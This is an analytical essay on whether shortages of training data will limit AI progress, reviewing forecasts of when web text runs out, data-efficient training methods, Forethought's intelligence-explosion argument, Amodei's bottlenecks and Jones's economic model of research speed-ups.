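In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known forecast of when developers would use up public human-written text. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of text each, or roughly 440 trillion tokens at four bytes a token. Their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

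They then adjusted this figure for quality and repetition. They thought developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, because much of it is too poor to be useful. They also thought that training on good text several times could be worth up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the web were usable and repetition made it worth four times as much, the effective stock would be about 400 trillion tokens, close to their estimate.

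The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028 and pass 400 trillion soon afterwards. A fuller calculation that allowed for limits on computing power gave a median date of 2028 and a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Developers who trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach that point about a year sooner.

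Villalobos and colleagues expected that developers would then turn to synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and did not predict that progress would stop. Developers have largely made this shift. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that shortages of good text have already reduced the gains from training on more of it. But it argues that reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace of progress in 2025. Developers also pay experts to produce examples. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from.

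The forecast was therefore more useful as a warning about one source of data than as a prediction of when progress would end. Computation is still growing much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for initial training quadruples. Five years at those rates would multiply computation by about 1,000 and text by 1.16.

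### Using computation in place of text

When text is scarce, the simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further repeats soon shrank.

Kim and colleagues studied how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text if computation were unlimited. Repeating the text too often made models worse at predicting new text, because they learned accidental details of the training set, a problem called overfitting. Larger models also overfit, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

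They largely solved this with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls a model's parameters towards zero, so that the model retains only patterns the data keep reinforcing. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models consistently performed better, and they could estimate how well a model with unlimited parameters would perform.

Ensembles did better still. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. Each model starts from different random numbers, so each may pick up different patterns.

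| Method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 |

Standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match the last result. That figure is an extrapolation to models nobody can build, but an actual ensemble of five models matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. The method worked even better for mathematics. Eight copies of an existing model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, together scored an average of 40.6% on three tests. A single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

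Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a small model can learn from it. Kim and colleagues had eight models generate text and then trained one model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, on that text and the original 200 million tokens. The smaller model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A model could also improve on a teacher of the same size. Like AlphaZero's gains from playing itself, these gains do not violate the data processing inequality.

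These results support the view that existing data contains more information than models have learned from it, but the gain may be a one-time improvement. When the researchers increased the text to as much as 1.6 billion tokens, the advantage stayed at about fivefold, and loss fell with more text at nearly the same rate for all methods. If training sets need to grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a fivefold gain replaces less than two years of growth. The largest training sets are also thousands of times bigger than any in these experiments, and the advantage might not hold at that scale.

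A larger exponent in the scaling law would be a bigger change. In these experiments the exponent was about 0.24, so halving the extra loss from limited text takes about 18 times as much text. The theory behind DeepMind's formula allows an exponent of one half, which would reduce that to four times as much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* urges researchers to look for methods with larger exponents, but Kim and colleagues found a way to save text without increasing the exponent.

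### Why Forethought expects a slowdown but not a halt

Forethought's essay describes a feedback loop it calls a software intelligence explosion. AI takes over the work of improving AI software, and each improvement lets it do that work faster, even though the supply of computer chips hardly changes. The essay argues that data shortages would slow this loop, but that it would still accelerate.

Data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. A developer may need more examples of the same kind, such as more encyclopedia articles, or better examples of a skill, such as an expert's solutions instead of a student's. It may also lack any examples of the skill. For instance, a company may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

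Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a serious problem during the loop. Researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments, and in forecasts of the loop they also keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation and data. However, some improvements only help in larger training runs. If software would have improved only half as fast without ever-larger runs, the loop might never accelerate. Forethought accepts this but counts it as a shortage of computation, because chips would be scarce however much data there was.

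The quality of training data becomes harder to improve once AI is better than people. Until then, developers can filter out bad text, hire experts, or set tasks based on software that people have already built. After that, people can no longer provide better examples, so an AI would have to spend a long time on each example to produce something better than its usual work, then train on the result. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, but it could rely on the exact rules of a game.

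The essay also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for the new method. A single paper explaining it would not be enough, because models need many varied examples to learn something well. AI could write the missing tutorials, but that would take time and computation, and models often learn less from such text than from human writing.

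Forethought argues that both problems would delay every stage of the loop by about the same proportion, which would leave its acceleration intact. The table shows an invented case in which each improvement would otherwise take two-thirds as long as the last:

| Improvement | No data problem | Same handicap each time | Growing handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
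| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |

Progress still speeds up if data problems make every improvement take 50% longer, but not if they multiply the time by 1.5 at the first improvement, 2.25 at the second and 3.375 at the third. A forecast of accelerating progress therefore depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant, and nobody has yet observed an AI improving itself well beyond human level. The slowdown might grow if better training examples take more and more computation to produce, since self-improvement has to run on a nearly fixed supply of chips. It might also shrink as AI gets better at learning.

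Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before the loop begins. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task still seems to help only a little with others, so developers might have to create training data for most parts of an AI researcher's job. Forethought accepts that this could cause a significant delay.

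### Whether AI will invent a better learner

After an intelligence explosion, AI would still need to learn thousands of jobs it had never trained on. Forethought expects this to be quick because AI would by then have invented a learner at least as sample-efficient as a person. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, such a learner would have about 300 years of experience to study. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

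People show that it is possible to learn from far fewer words than current models train on. By a rough calculation, someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is over 50,000 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the model covers far more subjects than any one person, and people also learn by seeing and doing. Even so, the fivefold saving found by Kim and colleagues would close very little of the gap.

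Forethought argues, against a common doubt, that a learner developed on digital tasks could handle messy real ones, because training methods transfer well even though trained models transfer badly. For example, the AlphaZero method can train a network to play either chess or Go, although a network trained only on chess can't play Go. Engineers designed the transformer for text, and it now also handles images and sound. Human learning evolved among hunters, but people can use it to understand string theory. AI developers could also test a new method on unfamiliar software and a few real jobs, then revise it, whereas evolution involved no deliberate testing or revision.

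This is a good answer to the doubt about transfer, but it doesn't show that AI will find such a method. Forethought bases its optimism on the speed of past software progress, and it admits that much of that progress may have come from better data. It also says it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has risen. If people produced much of the past gains by writing better examples, the trend is weak evidence that AI could make similar gains without that help. AI would also have to find the new method while it was still a poor learner itself, when the paradigm tax is highest.

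Forethought's essay considers several ways AI could learn more efficiently. Models need enormous amounts of text for training but already learn quickly from material in their prompts, and the essay expects this ability to improve greatly. AI could also practise on synthetic versions of a job, or search for methods unlike today's neural networks. These possibilities make the premise plausible, but none has yet produced a system that learns new jobs as efficiently as people do. Competitions that fix the amount of training text could provide better evidence. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes one, called slowrun, that allows 100 million tokens and almost unlimited computation. If scores in such competitions improved rapidly for several years, and with larger amounts of text, the premise would have much stronger support.

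Data limits what even an ideal learner can infer. Shannon's perfect reasoner chose the wrong reading after four letters. Recordings of 1,000 doctors over four months would show how they treat patients, but not which patients would be alive ten years later. Some companies may also refuse to share records that give them an advantage. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay enough to persuade them, or offer each company a private version of the AI, but it recognises that distrust, employees' resistance and legal barriers could prevent such deals.

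### How much more intelligence helps

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns to forecast what a very capable AI would achieve. An air force with plenty of pilots but too few planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring another pilot. He suggests considering the marginal return to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon.

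He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things could still hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
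- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and ethical limits on experiments all slow things down.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example.

The first three largely match the reasons cells, storms and world events are hard to predict. Amodei nevertheless rejects the conclusion that AI would add little to biology. He says that sceptics picture a program that analyses data it is given, while he means a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, directs robots and human assistants, and invents new instruments. Such an AI could obtain the observations it lacked. He also points out that short-run limits may not be permanent. A better AI can't get more data out of an old particle accelerator, but it might help people build a new one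 sooner.

Amodei thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Many of them are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing, and he argues that people could have made them earlier. Biologists had known about the natural CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. This delay is similar to Swanson's undiscovered public knowledge. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

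He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes nine months of planning and analysis and three months in the laboratory. The project lasts ten years. An AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would finish in two and a half years. Most further gains would have to come from needing fewer rounds or inventing quicker experiments. If the AI chose its experiments so well that it needed only five rounds, it would finish in 15 months.

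The forecast of 50 to 100 years is a judgement based on history, and Amodei calls it a guess. He heads an AI company, so he has an interest in high expectations, although he was previously a biologist. Some readers think he is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, one commenter doubts that anyone can be confident his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. That doubt is fair for laboratory methods and regulations, but much less so for the laws of physics or a disease that takes ten years to develop.

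### Economic models of research bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turns this idea into a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The tasks depend on each other, so a very fast one cannot make up for a slow one. A laboratory divides its budget among them to make progress as quickly as possible.

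In his main example, machines account for a third of spending and people for the rest. With bottlenecks of medium strength, each group's share of the spending is also its share of the delay. If machines became infinitely good at their existing tasks, a third of the delay would disappear, which would make research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the money it had saved on the remaining tasks, which would speed them up 1.5 times again. Research would therefore become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast. In general,

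greatest speed-up = 1 / (share of original spending on tasks that AI has not improved)²

Machines already do so well at some tasks that further improvement barely matters. If they became 100 times as productive, research would speed up 2.04 times, so going from 100 to infinity adds very little. Taking over more of the work makes a much bigger difference:

| What an infinitely capable AI does | Share of original spending left | Greatest speed-up |
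|---|---|---|
| Half of existing machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All existing machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| Those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| Those and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| Those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The last figure holds only if AI improves every machine without limit, including microscopes and particle accelerators. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, a sixth of the original spending remains on top of the fifteenth left for people, and the greatest speed-up falls from 225 times to about 18 times. Jones therefore expects results to vary widely by field. AI might speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but only modestly in drug development.

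By the same formula, AI would have to eliminate bottlenecks that account for just over two-thirds of the original spending to achieve the tenfold increase that Amodei forecasts for biology. His virtual biologist might do that if it could run most laboratory work through robots, but probably not if people still had to do most of that work by hand.

The evidence for bottlenecks of this strength comes mainly from an earlier study, which Jones co-wrote, of how teams of people with different records performed in hundreds of fields, but machines may combine with people differently than people do with each other. Jones also gives an example from his own work: a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Similarly, he says AlphaFold transformed one step of drug design without greatly speeding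 up the whole process.

The share of tasks that AI can take over matters most in this model, and researchers have not measured it for most fields. Jones suggests breaking research projects into small tasks and testing people and AI on each one, as some benchmarks already do for machine-learning papers. But a fixed list of tasks could miss new methods that make a slow task unnecessary, which may be the best way past it. AlphaFold, for example, removed the need to measure some proteins.

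Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, reach a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. In *Intelligence saturation*, a post about their model, Kording compares the economy to a baseball player. A better brain would help the player judge where the ball is going, but muscles would still limit the player's speed. He and Marinescu divide work into tasks that people can do entirely with information and tasks that need a physical presence. If each kind of work needs the other, more intelligence helps less and less unless physical capacity grows too.

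One reader replied that clumsy software may be the main limit on robots today, in which case better AI would also expand physical capacity. This could undermine the model for work such as assembling cars or moving laboratory samples, but it would not make cells divide sooner. Kording says the result depends on how easily virtual services can replace physical ones, which nobody is measuring.

### Three forecasts compared

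Forecasts of how much existing data will limit the same AI can differ widely depending on whether it is working on a mathematical proof, a protein's structure or a drug's effect in patients.

| | Mathematical proof | Structure of an ordinary protein | A drug's effect in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the answer? | Axioms, definitions and logic | Mostly the protein's sequence and the laws of physics | The patients' biology, the disease, and how people live and take the drug |
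| What can check it? | A proof checker, once someone has stated the problem correctly | A laboratory measurement | A trial that assigns the drug at random |
| How long does a new observation take? | None is needed | Often months, sometimes years | Months to years, or decades for some long-term effects |

The effect of faster thinking depends on how much of a project is waiting. The times below are invented, but they show what happens when an AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person and everything else stays the same:

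| Project | Thinking by a person | Waiting for observations | Total with the AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 12 months | None | About 4 days | 100 times |
| Protein, with a measurement | 6 months | 6 months | About 6 months | 2 times |
| Drug | 12 months | 5 years | About 5 years | 1.2 times |

A forecast about proofs can rely mainly on how capable models are and how much computation they get. The AI-written proofs of recent open problems needed no new observations. An individual problem may still go unsolved for a long time, because an answer can be too hard for anyone to find even when the axioms determine it.

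For proteins, the forecast depends on whether the prediction is good enough to use without a measurement. If it is, the project in the table takes about two days instead of six months. Skipping the measurement is already reasonable for many single proteins with plenty of known relatives. Researchers would be wise to keep it for a protein that switches between two shapes, or for a new drug in an unfamiliar binding site.

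In drug development, choosing better candidates could help much more than thinking faster. If one candidate in ten works and each trial takes five years, a company that tests candidates one after another will need an average of ten trials, or 50 years, to find a good one. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the average would fall to two trials, or ten years. Companies can run trials side by side, so in practice much of the saving would be in money and the number of patients needed. How far AI can raise the success rate depends partly on the biological data it learns from, and models of cells are still poor at predicting the effects of new changes.

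A drug that works very well is easier to test. Amodei notes that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 385 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 50% to 60%. If the drug raises survival to 70%, about 90 patients in each group are enough.

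Needing fewer patients would make a trial cheaper and quicker to fill, but a trial measuring five-year survival would still take five years. A blood test that predicted five-year survival early could shorten the wait. To find out whether the test was reliable, researchers would first have to follow patients for five years, unless an earlier study had stored blood samples and recorded who survived.
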